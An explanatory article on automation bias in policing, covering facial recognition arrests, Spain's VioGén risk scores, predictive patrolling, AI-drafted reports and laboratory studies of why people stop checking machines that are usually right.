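# Automation bias and over-reliance in police use of decision-support and recording technology

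## What automation bias is and which police tools it affects

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits. Police officers now use software that estimates risk, raises alarms, searches for faces and writes text. An officer who accepts its output without checking it may arrest the wrong person or leave someone in danger.

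A recent English case shows automation bias on a small scale. In October 2025 West Midlands Police gave Birmingham's safety advisory group a report on the supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club due to play in the city. The report said the club's last match in Britain was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such game took place. An interviewee from the force told inspectors that the game came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, according to *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* by the chief inspector of constabulary (Cooke, 2026). A quick check of a fixture list would have exposed the mistake. The Home Affairs Committee concluded in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that the force had not done "even basic due diligence" on its information.

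The imaginary game probably changed little by itself. Eight days earlier, the group had already advised that away fans should get no tickets, after a police briefing that did not mention the game. Cooke also blamed confirmation bias, as the force had overstated the part Maccabi fans played in earlier disorder in Amsterdam. Automation bias and confirmation bias often occur together in real cases. Following a machine mainly when its output fits what one already believes is called selective adherence.

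### Errors of commission and omission

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in research for NASA in the 1990s. Mosier and colleagues defined it as a tendency to let a machine's cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of decision software in hiring, uses this wording as the formal definition. Seeking can fail when someone never looks for other evidence, and processing can fail when they see that the evidence conflicts with the machine but follow the machine anyway. In *Automation*, the final report on some of the NASA work, Skitka treats these as competing explanations and describes experiments to tell them apart.

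A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice when other available evidence contradicts it. Skitka's definition is slightly wider and includes people who follow the advice without verifying it. The clearest police examples involve facial recognition. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, recounts how officers arrested Angela Lipps for a North Dakota bank fraud based on a face search, although she had proof that she had been in Tennessee at the time. The investigators seem not to have looked for such evidence. Officers can also disregard evidence they have seen. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, quotes Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, on this point. According to Thompson, officials of the US immigration agency ICE said that an officer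 may ignore a birth certificate if the agency's face-matching app identifies someone as a foreigner.

An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to score the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer more of it. New York Times reporters looked at a judicial review of 98 killings and found that VioGén had scored 55 of the women at negligible or low risk (*An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her*, The Star, 2024).

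Some of those 55 are probably omission errors, but the count alone can't show how many. A case is an omission error only if the officer had other evidence of danger, such as a threat in the woman's statement, and gave it less weight because the score was low. The criminologist Juan José Medina says in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* that nobody has done the studies that would show how police officers use the scores.

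### What automation bias is not

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less often than its real error rate warrants. For example, a control-room operator who used to open the camera picture behind every alert may now open only one in twenty. If the system doesn't fail, this can go on for years without harm. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping because attention plays a central part in both. Complacency leads an operator to skip the picture, but an operator who does look at it may still show automation bias by trusting the alert over the picture.

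Over-reliance means depending on a tool more than its accuracy in the case at hand justifies, so trusting an accurate tool is not automation bias. Accuracy can vary with the input. A face search that performs well on passport photographs may deserve very little trust when the input is a blurred frame from a shop camera.

VioGén shows how hard it can be for outsiders to distinguish over-reliance from justified agreement. Officers may raise a score by hand, but AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) cites a 2014 study in which they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, and officials gave the New York Times about the same figure a decade later. Officers who accepted every score without checking it and officers who examined each file and mostly agreed could both produce a figure like that. About 8% of the women whom the program put at negligible risk later reported further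 harm, so an officer who accepted such a score was usually right, judging by later reports. The informative cases are those in which the score conflicted with the rest of the file, and an overall acceptance rate does not show what officers did in them.

Automation bias is also distinct from faults in the software or its data. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the example of the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. A software error produced the faulty accounts, and automation bias followed when people found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were stealing than that the computer was wrong.

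Police tools have many faults of the first sort. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) summarises research on programs that treat arrest records as a measure of crime. Police record more arrests where they patrol more, and the program then directs them back to the same streets. An officer who questioned every output could still be misled, because the local records available for checking it are skewed in the same way.

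In *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, Adensamer and Klausner (2021) explain why prejudice matters more in software than in a person. They imagine a caseworker with an unconscious prejudice who handles twelve cases a day, 250 days a year, exposing about 3,000 people a year to it. If the same prejudice is built into a program that 300 caseworkers must use, it can affect 900,000 people a year. They call the first "retail bias" and the second "wholesale bias". Human review, in which a person checks the output before anyone acts on it, is supposed to stop wholesale errors one case at a time, but automation bias is a reason to expect that it often won't.

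### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In a 1997 paper that later writers still draw on, Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into four categories. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting automation that could help. Abuse means that designers automate a function, and managers introduce it, without due regard for how it will affect human performance.

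*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives civilian examples of operators relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

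Disuse commonly begins with false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who ignored the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined. If the thing sought is rare enough, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms, and people learn to ignore the detector. In policing that may be a sensible response. It becomes algorithm aversion only when someone rejects a machine's advice even though following it would improve decisions. Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias, and researchers now sometimes study the two together. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for example, compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. A police force can easily have both problems at once, if its officers ignore constant alarms from one system but believe every match from another.

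Discussions of individual officers tend to miss the category of abuse. If Thompson's account of the ICE app is right, an officer who disregards a birth certificate is doing what the agency permits and may have no cognitive bias. The over-reliance is then part of the agency's policy. Kahn and colleagues point out that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, depending on their training, doctrine and procedures.

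### From aviation to medicine to policing

The early research focused on pilots, though Skitka's report already mentions nuclear power plants and medical diagnosis as fields that were automating in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, places the first descriptions of automation bias in aviation and later ones in software that advises doctors. The idea carried over to medicine fairly directly. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an omission error means failing to notice a mistake in a prescription, and a commission error means accepting a false alert.

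Research on automation bias in policing came later and relies more on findings from other fields than on its own tests. Adensamer and Klausner describe misplaced faith in the supposed infallibility of biometric evidence, and Kahn and colleagues list policing among the fields where more sophisticated AI tools have made the problem grow. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names aviation, task monitoring and medical diagnosis as the settings in its review of the evidence for automation bias. It adds that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

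In Skitka's simulated flights, participants knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the automated aid was not, so they could find the right answer whenever the two disagreed. Detectives have no equally reliable check, because witnesses misremember, suspects lie, and paperwork may be out of date. Borrowing the concept from aviation tends to hide this difference. An officer who prefers a machine's output to a weak alibi may be biased or may be making a fair judgement, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

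### What the tools hand to an officer

How much an officer can check depends heavily on what the tool produces. Police tools mainly produce predictions or scores, alerts, ranked lists of matches, recordings, or drafted text. Most are decision-support tools, meaning software that scores, ranks, matches or alerts and leaves the decision to a person.

Forecasts are hard to check because the events have not happened yet. VioGén's ratings are forecasts, as are the crime predictions that programs such as PRECOBS in Germany make from past records. Officers can still examine the evidence for a forecast, including the victim's own account, earlier calls to the address, a suspect's access to weapons, and what colleagues know about the street. Other scores concern the present and are much easier to test. ELITE, a program Palantir developed for ICE, attaches an "Address Confidence" score to the supposed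 homes of people the agency may deport. Officers could check an address by watching the door or looking for a recent tenancy record. An officer who testified about a raid in Oregon compared the program to Google Maps and, Laperruque writes, did not know what data its recommendations came from.

Officers receive alerts without asking for them and have little time to respond, but they can check some kinds against other evidence. After a number-plate alert, an officer can reread the plate and compare the make and colour of the car. After a face alert, the officer can look at the person and ask for a name, and after a gunshot alert, the officer may find casings on the ground or neighbours who heard something. Alerts about behaviour are harder to check. According to Laperruque, the US Border Patrol runs software over its number-plate records and marks vehicles as suspicious because of their driving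 patterns. At the roadside, the officer has little other evidence beyond the driver's explanation of the journey, and is already suspicious when hearing it.

A facial recognition search after a crime returns a candidate list, a ranking of the faces most similar to the one in the picture. Some face will usually rank first. Adensamer and Klausner point out that as fingerprint and DNA databases grow, close but false matches become more likely, so a search can turn up a suspect even when the culprit isn't in the database. The same reasoning should hold for faces. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit over an arrest in Florida, alleges that an officer treated such a list as a near-certain identification.

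Corroboration here means evidence independent of the machine's output that supports or refutes it, such as the person's whereabouts that day, work and bank records, a vehicle or a tattoo. A witness picking the same face from a set of photographs provides weaker support than it may seem, because the software chose that face for its resemblance to the culprit. Officers may know that a match needs corroboration and make the arrest without it. According to the complaint reported in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the arresting officer testified that a face match required corroboration and that there was none.

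Body-worn cameras belong in this section because Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias depends on what a person stops doing. Mosier and Skitka were not writing about cameras, and a camera recommends nothing, but people may still treat its footage as complete. An officer may then take thinner notes, a supervisor may ask fewer questions, and a juror may assume that whatever the camera missed did not happen. The juror's mistake resembles an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because no alarm sounded. Footage can be checked against a second camera, physical traces, witnesses, and the officer's memory and notes.

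Recordings are still useful. Cooke's inspectors could establish what West Midlands Police had told the safety advisory group in its meetings because the meetings were recorded. They could not establish what Dutch police had told the force in a video call about the Amsterdam disorder, because nobody had recorded the call and the officer who took handwritten notes had disposed of them. A recording was the best available evidence of who said what, though it would be weaker evidence of what a person beside the camera could see.

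Drafted text is the newest of the five. Examples include the Copilot search in Birmingham and software that turns body-worn camera audio into a police report for the officer to correct and sign. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, note that such tools can introduce errors even when officers review the result. Officers are in one respect better placed to check these reports than the output of any other tool, because they were at the scene. They can also compare the draft with the footage, which will reveal a sentence the software invented but not something the camera missed, since that will be absent from both. To catch such an omission, the officer needs a memory or a witness account that is independent of the draft and the footage.

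## Why people stop checking a machine that is usually right

Officers can check most tools against other information, but they may stop once a tool has been right for months. Most of what psychologists know about this comes from laboratory experiments, many of them with students flying simulated aircraft. The tasks are artificial, but their advantage over police work is that the experimenter knows exactly when the machine was wrong and what the person could have seen by looking elsewhere.

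### An imperfect aid beside perfect gauges

Skitka gave 80 undergraduates a flight task on a desktop computer. Each student watched four gauges and a map while using a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target. The joystick task needed the most constant attention. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map, the student had to press the correct button. If the student didn't respond to a gauge, it went back to normal after ten seconds. Each student faced 100 of these events over eight flights of about eight minutes each.

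Forty of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map could not. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six, so it was 94% reliable in each respect. The other students had only the gauges and the map.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

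The aid still raised the total score. Students who had it got an average of 88.67 of the 100 events right, against 83.68 for those who did not. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students got 83.03 right with it and 71.85 without it. On the 12 events where it failed, they got 5.64 right with it and 11.83 without it. Each failure lowered the score about four times as much as each correct prompt raised it. If students had relied on a less accurate aid in the same way, it would have stopped raising the total score once it failed on about one event in five.

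That break-even point is a rough estimate, partly because Skitka counted any button press, even of the wrong button, as noticing an unannounced event. It also gives every event equal weight, which a police force can't do with a risk score because one missed killing outweighs a great many correct forecasts.

On average, the students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Their estimate gave them good reason to watch the gauges, yet they missed two in five of the events the aid failed to announce. Errors were more common among students who agreed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Skitka writes that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in the same report show the opposite, with students who thought the aid failed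 more often tending to make fewer errors.

The aid did not seem to make the job easier either. Students who had it found the task as difficult as the others did and steered no better, so any attention they saved by watching the gauges less did not measurably improve their flying.

### Steady automation and competing tasks

Skitka compared having an aid with having none, while an earlier experiment varied how reliable the automation was. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunction that the routine missed. For some of them, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For the rest, it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

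People using a routine with a constant success rate detected 33% of its failures, while people using one whose success rate varied detected 82%. The gap took about 20 minutes to appear. A high success rate can't be the whole explanation, because some people in the constant group had a routine that performed poorly throughout. Part of the problem seems to be that the routine's performance never changed, so nothing prompted them to check it again.

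In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor, with no steering or fuel to manage. They caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the machine's reliability varied. So people could do the monitoring, but they neglected it when other work competed for their attention.

These routines failed fairly often, but real systems may fail so rarely that an operator has never seen a failure. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to those conditions by making the automation fail only once in a session. Many people who had other tasks to do missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

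The pattern is less clear in experiments on prescribing medicines. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the researchers expected complex tasks and interruptions to produce more automation-bias errors, but neither did. One possible reason is that a prescription is still on the screen after an interruption, while a pilot who is busy steering may never see a gauge that strays for ten seconds. Evidence on time pressure is also mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reviews earlier findings and suggests that its effect may depend on the task or setting.

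If this explanation is right, workload should matter most for officers who handle live alerts. A control-room operator with a radio and six screens is in much the same position as the students with the joystick. A detective looking through a candidate list at a desk can come back to it after a phone call. The detective may still accept a bad match, but probably for reasons other than workload.

### How attention moves away from the evidence

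Parasuraman and Manzey combined findings like these into a model of how attention shifts. The model starts with complacency potential, their term for a person's tendency to be less watchful with a particular machine. This tendency is stronger when the machine is reliable and consistent, and it also depends on the person, including their general attitude to technology.

A person with this tendency can still monitor well. The tendency begins to affect behaviour when other tasks compete for attention, or when the person is tired or poorly motivated. The person may then stop looking at the evidence, or may look at it without taking it in. An officer could open a victim's statement and scroll to the end without noticing that it contradicts the risk score. A computer log would record that the officer had opened the statement, but that would prove very little about whether the officer considered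 it.

Failing to check the machine usually does no harm, because the machine is usually right. The person sees no harm and becomes even less watchful, and this cycle can continue for a long time. When the machine does fail, the person makes an omission or commission error. If the person notices the failure, trust falls and checking increases for a while. Otherwise, nothing seems to have gone wrong and the cycle continues.

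The model explains the 1993 results well. People whose automation kept changing had regular reminders that it could fail, and people with no other tasks had nothing else to attend to. But the model doesn't specify how much each of its many influences matters, so it is hard to use for predicting a result, even though it can easily explain one afterwards.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety and human error, had already objected to the idea of complacency. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), they called it a folk model, meaning a familiar word that takes the place of an explanation. An operator misses a failure, and an investigator infers from the miss that the operator was complacent, then says that complacency caused the miss. The reasoning is circular, and no evidence could count against it.

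Parasuraman and Manzey replied that researchers can measure attention separately from errors, by tracking people's eyes or recording which information they open. In one study of air traffic controllers, those who missed a conflict between two aircraft had looked at the radar display less often than those who spotted it. Researchers can also compare how often someone checks the machine with how often its failure rate would justify checking. The psychologist Neville Moray had argued for a standard of this kind, because even someone who monitors sensibly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure happens.

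This answer works well in the laboratory but is much weaker in an inquiry into a wrongful arrest, where nobody tracked the officer's eyes and the investigators already know the outcome. Calling the officer complacent only restates that the officer didn't check. It may also end the inquiry before anyone asks how many cases the officer had that day or whether a supervisor expected a quick arrest. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, later broadened the criticism to the common habit of treating people as components of a work system.

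### When a check stops seeming worth the trouble

People may also stop checking because it takes time and, after a long run of correct outputs, seems to achieve nothing. The numbers in the following example are only illustrative.

Suppose that it takes 5 minutes to check a tool's output, and that acting on a wrong output costs 2,000 minutes of work to put right. Suppose also that a check always reveals an error if there is one. A check is then worth making when

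probability of an error × loss from an error > cost of the check

With these numbers, checking every output saves more time than it takes only if the probability is higher than 5/2,000, or 1 in 400.

The user doesn't know the real error rate and has to estimate it from experience. By a simple rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace, the estimated chance of an error on the next use is 1/(n + 2) after n uses without one. The estimate is one half before the first use, 1 in 10 after 8 uses and 1 in 100 after 98. It reaches the threshold of 1 in 400 after 398 uses and falls just below it after 399, when the user stops checking.

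Suppose the user bears only a quarter of the loss and somebody else bears the rest. The user now loses 500 minutes to an error, so the threshold rises to 5/500, or 1 in 100. This user stops checking after 99 uses, even though the tool is no more accurate and an error does the same total harm. In a wrongful arrest, the person arrested bears most of the harm, and the officer who could have prevented it may bear very little.

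Stopping would do little damage if the tool were that accurate. But the user has counted uses in which no error came to light, and some of them may have contained errors. Suppose the tool is wrong once in every 100 uses. If the user's checks revealed every error, the chance of seeing none in 399 uses would be about 2%. If the checks were hasty and revealed only one error in ten, although the user believed they revealed them all, that chance would be about 67%. For the user who stops after 99 uses, the chance of having seen no errors would be about 91%.

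Once the user stops checking, their estimate of the tool's error rate can only become less accurate, because they count every further error as a success unless a complaint, a court case or some other outside event exposes it. After 1,000 uses with no visible error, the user would put the error rate at about 1 in 1,000, although the tool would probably have made about ten mistakes.

Some police tools are especially likely to mislead their users because their errors can go unnoticed. A wrong face match may come to light because the suspect has an alibi. But when a crime forecast sends a patrol to a quiet street, nothing looks like an error, and the officers may even believe they deterred a burglary. If a woman with a low VioGén score never contacts the police again, the score looks correct whether the violence has stopped or she has given up reporting it.

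Records of human review don't necessarily show whether anyone is checking the tool. Four hundred approvals in a row are equally good evidence that the tool works and that nobody is checking it, but a supervisor may assume that it works. VioGén's 95% acceptance rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, raises the same problem with records that contain only approvals and rejections.

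Some experimental evidence suggests that effort affects whether people correct a machine's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says that people are more likely to defer to software when its output is harder to verify independently.

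The effort of checking does not fully explain why people stop. The students in Skitka's experiment needed only a glance to check a gauge, and they believed the aid failed far more often than it did. Most of them would have looked if they had carefully weighed the effort against the risk. But they had little to lose from a mistake in a simulated flight. Their behaviour probably reflects both drifting attention and low stakes, which the experiment was not designed to separate.

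### Whether experience protects people

The best-known recent test suggests that skill helps people resist over-reliance, but not nearly enough for a force to solve the problem by giving the riskiest tools to its most experienced officers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the test, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

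When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy among inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists resisted more of the bad advice, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. By the rule in the example above, someone who had just seen ten correct suggestions would expect about one error in twelve. The real rate in the next 40 was almost one in three, which made the experiment a fairly harsh test. A working hospital system would probably not cause so large a drop.

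Less experienced people may benefit most from good advice and also be the most easily misled by bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from an AI model improved the performance of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. Biased answers from the model sharply reduced the gains. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong outputs more often. It also describes a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they had been with no advice. New police recruits might therefore gain the most from a decision-support tool but also be the least able to notice its errors.

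Knowing about AI is different from being good at the task, and there is conflicting evidence on how it affects over-reliance. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study also scored each person's background in AI, based on their knowledge, familiarity and experience of using it.

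People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make officers trust it more at first.

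That conclusion needs some caution. The curve measures how often people switched, and switching was sometimes right because the survey assigned correct and incorrect advice at random. There were also few people at the top of the scale, as only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

The same two researchers and Laura Resnick Samotin later gave the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which everyone could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the researchers counted only the trials in which the advice was wrong,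 and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The cadets also paid more attention than the comparison group to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the description said that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it said that the adviser was still in testing. The comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. A sensible user ought to give more weight to a better-tested adviser, and the difference suggests that the cadets did not distrust all advice equally.

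Why the cadets did better is less clear. The researchers favour military education as the explanation, but the experiment did not test it. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft to begin with, scoring 77% in the practice rounds against 52% for the comparison group. They took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI advice familiar to most people. A person's background in AI did not significantly predict their errors once the researchers had accounted for the other differences. This seems to conflict with the curve from the larger survey, but the two results may not directly contradict each other, because one concerns all switching and the other only switching to a wrong answer.

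The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and treats this as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include every easy round with AI advice. It covers 516 trials for the cadets, and including every such round would give about 524 (236 cadets × five rounds × the four in nine conditions with AI advice). In many of those rounds, the advice must have matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer would then have been counted as rejecting the advice.

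Other experiments show people making too little use of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which doctors had access to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. The model did well on its own on the cases, but access to it did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning. A later trial found a modest improvement. But *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which doctors followed a language model's advice even when it was wrong.

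One explanation is that people weigh their trust in the machine against their confidence in themselves. *Stuck on Suggestions* attributes this idea to a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, which found that people tend to go along with automation when they trust it more than their own judgement. The survey by Horowitz and Kahn is consistent with this, since people who had done well in the practice rounds were less likely to change their answers. *Autonomous Research Agents* adds that people who overestimate their own skill tend to rely on AI too little. A detective who is proud of their memory for faces might dismiss a correct facial recognition match, yet accept a poor risk score because they don't trust their own judgement of statistics.

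## How officers use crime predictions and risk scores

Officers usually have their own view before they see a crime prediction or risk score. A patrol officer knows which streets had burglaries last month, and an officer who has just interviewed a victim has some idea of how much danger she is in. Most research on these tools examines whether officers give up that view when a program's output contradicts it. In experiments they often keep it, which is only partly reassuring because they may also keep a mistaken view when the program is right.

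### How a prediction reaches an officer

A place-based prediction starts with records of the times and locations of past crimes. A program divides the map into small areas, uses the records to estimate how much crime each area will have during the next shift or week, and ranks the areas. The officer typically sees a map with the highest-ranked areas marked. The calculation can be very simple. A design filed with the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials, describes an algorithm for an experiment with Colombian police. The algorithm averaged the latest crime figure for a neighbourhood with the mean for the last three neighbourhoods from the same city, and recommended patrolling wherever the result was highest.

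A personal risk score starts with answers about one case. VioGén, the Spanish program for domestic violence, adds up the answers using preset weights, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a summary by a foundation that audits algorithms. In its simplest form, a score of this kind is

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where each a is an answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and each w is the weight of that question. The program then converts the score into a risk level. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has run VioGén since its early stages, said that the heaviest weights go to the items that studies link most closely to repeat violence, but would not disclose the formula. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* quotes this statement and describes what follows from the level. At the lowest levels, officers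 discreetly check on the woman from time to time. At the highest, the measures include an alarm button.

Officers use discretion both after the program calculates a score and before, when they turn a conversation into answers. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes a VioGén question about whether the aggressor has shown controlling behaviours. An officer must decide whether reading a partner's messages counts. If a yes added 2 points and medium risk began at 10, answering yes would move a woman with 9 points up to medium risk. An officer who was worried about her could raise her level this way and then truthfully record that they had kept the program's result.

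Officers exercise most of their discretion after they receive a patrol map, when they decide whether to visit the marked area, how long to stay and whom to stop. A burglary forecast does not identify burglars, so an officer who treats everyone in a marked street as a suspect is relying on it for information it does not contain.

### Dutch officers and advice that fits their judgement

*Just like I thought*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, reports the best-known experiment on this subject. The researchers gave 124 Dutch officers short descriptions of up to three crimes: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, the officer chose between two locations to intercept the fleeing offenders. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the locations.

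Interviews with other officers had shown which location most would prefer. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the offenders to head for the motorway in a fast car, so a location near the motorway fitted their judgement. The experiment had a 2×2 design, which independently varied whether the recommendation fitted or conflicted with officers' usual judgement and whether it came with a one-sentence explanation. The officers completed 294 descriptions in all.

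Officers' average trust in advice that fitted their judgement was about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, with or without an explanation. For conflicting advice, it was 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Fit raised trust by an estimated 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Each additional point of trust raised the odds of following the advice by about 28%. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias.

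The results support a weaker conclusion. Officers' average trust in conflicting advice was still above the middle of the scale. The article does not report how often officers followed each kind of advice, but its regression results imply that they chose the recommended location about 170 times out of 294. Only 132 of the recommendations matched their judgement, so officers must have followed at least about 38 of the 162 conflicting ones, or nearly one in four.

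Some of those officers might have chosen the same location without any advice. The researchers could have estimated how often this happened from another group, which received no recommendation, but they left that group out of the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses. It can be sensible to trust advice more when it matches one's own judgement, since two fairly reliable sources are more likely to be right when they agree. The descriptions had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the officers' preference for advice they agreed with made their decisions worse.

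The explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust. The estimated effect was 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.40, so explanations could still affect trust as much as fit does.

Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, looked at explanations more closely, with 180 members of the public but only 12 retired Dutch police officers. Participants chose where to send patrols in eight rounds. In each round, they read some investigation notes and picked a location, saw an AI assistant's choice, and then made a final decision. The assistant was right in half of the rounds. Some participants saw only its choice, while others also received an explanation in text, charts or both.

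Retired officers who received both text and charts trusted the assistant more than the other officers did but did not make better decisions. Each group had only about three officers, so this is weak evidence. No type of explanation helped members of the public follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, but they rated charts, with or without text, as more useful than no explanation. A police force that asked its officers whether they liked the explanations could therefore get favorable answers even if the explanations did not improve their decisions.

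### When a score contradicts other evidence

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave participants strong evidence against a score and compared the score with equivalent advice from a person. Neither of the Dutch experiments above did both. The study was about schools rather than policing. Participants in the Netherlands played school board members and chose which of three new teachers would lose her contract. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

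Half of the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that human experts had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The table shows the share of participants who followed the scores and dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Study | Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
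| March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In the first two studies, the differences between the algorithm and the experts were small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the experts. They answered a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax authorities had wrongly accused families of fraud and had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was small and could have been due to chance.

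These rates are far below those in Skitka's flight simulator, where students followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions. The tasks differed in ways that matter for police work. The school board members had no other work to do, had not come to trust the score through a long run of correct results, and had the contrary evidence in the same table as the score. The studies therefore tested whether people disregard evidence they have seen, but not whether a score stops them looking for evidence.

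The March 2020 study also tested selective adherence. The teacher with the lowest score had either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. This evidence is fairly thin because the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and most of it came from participants who thought human experts had produced the score. In that group, 12.9% dismissed the teacher when she had the Moroccan name and 6.2% when she had a Dutch one. When the score came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%.

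Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat the effect as common to both sources because the difference between them could be due to chance. That interpretation is fair, but it leaves little direct evidence that people followed the algorithm selectively.

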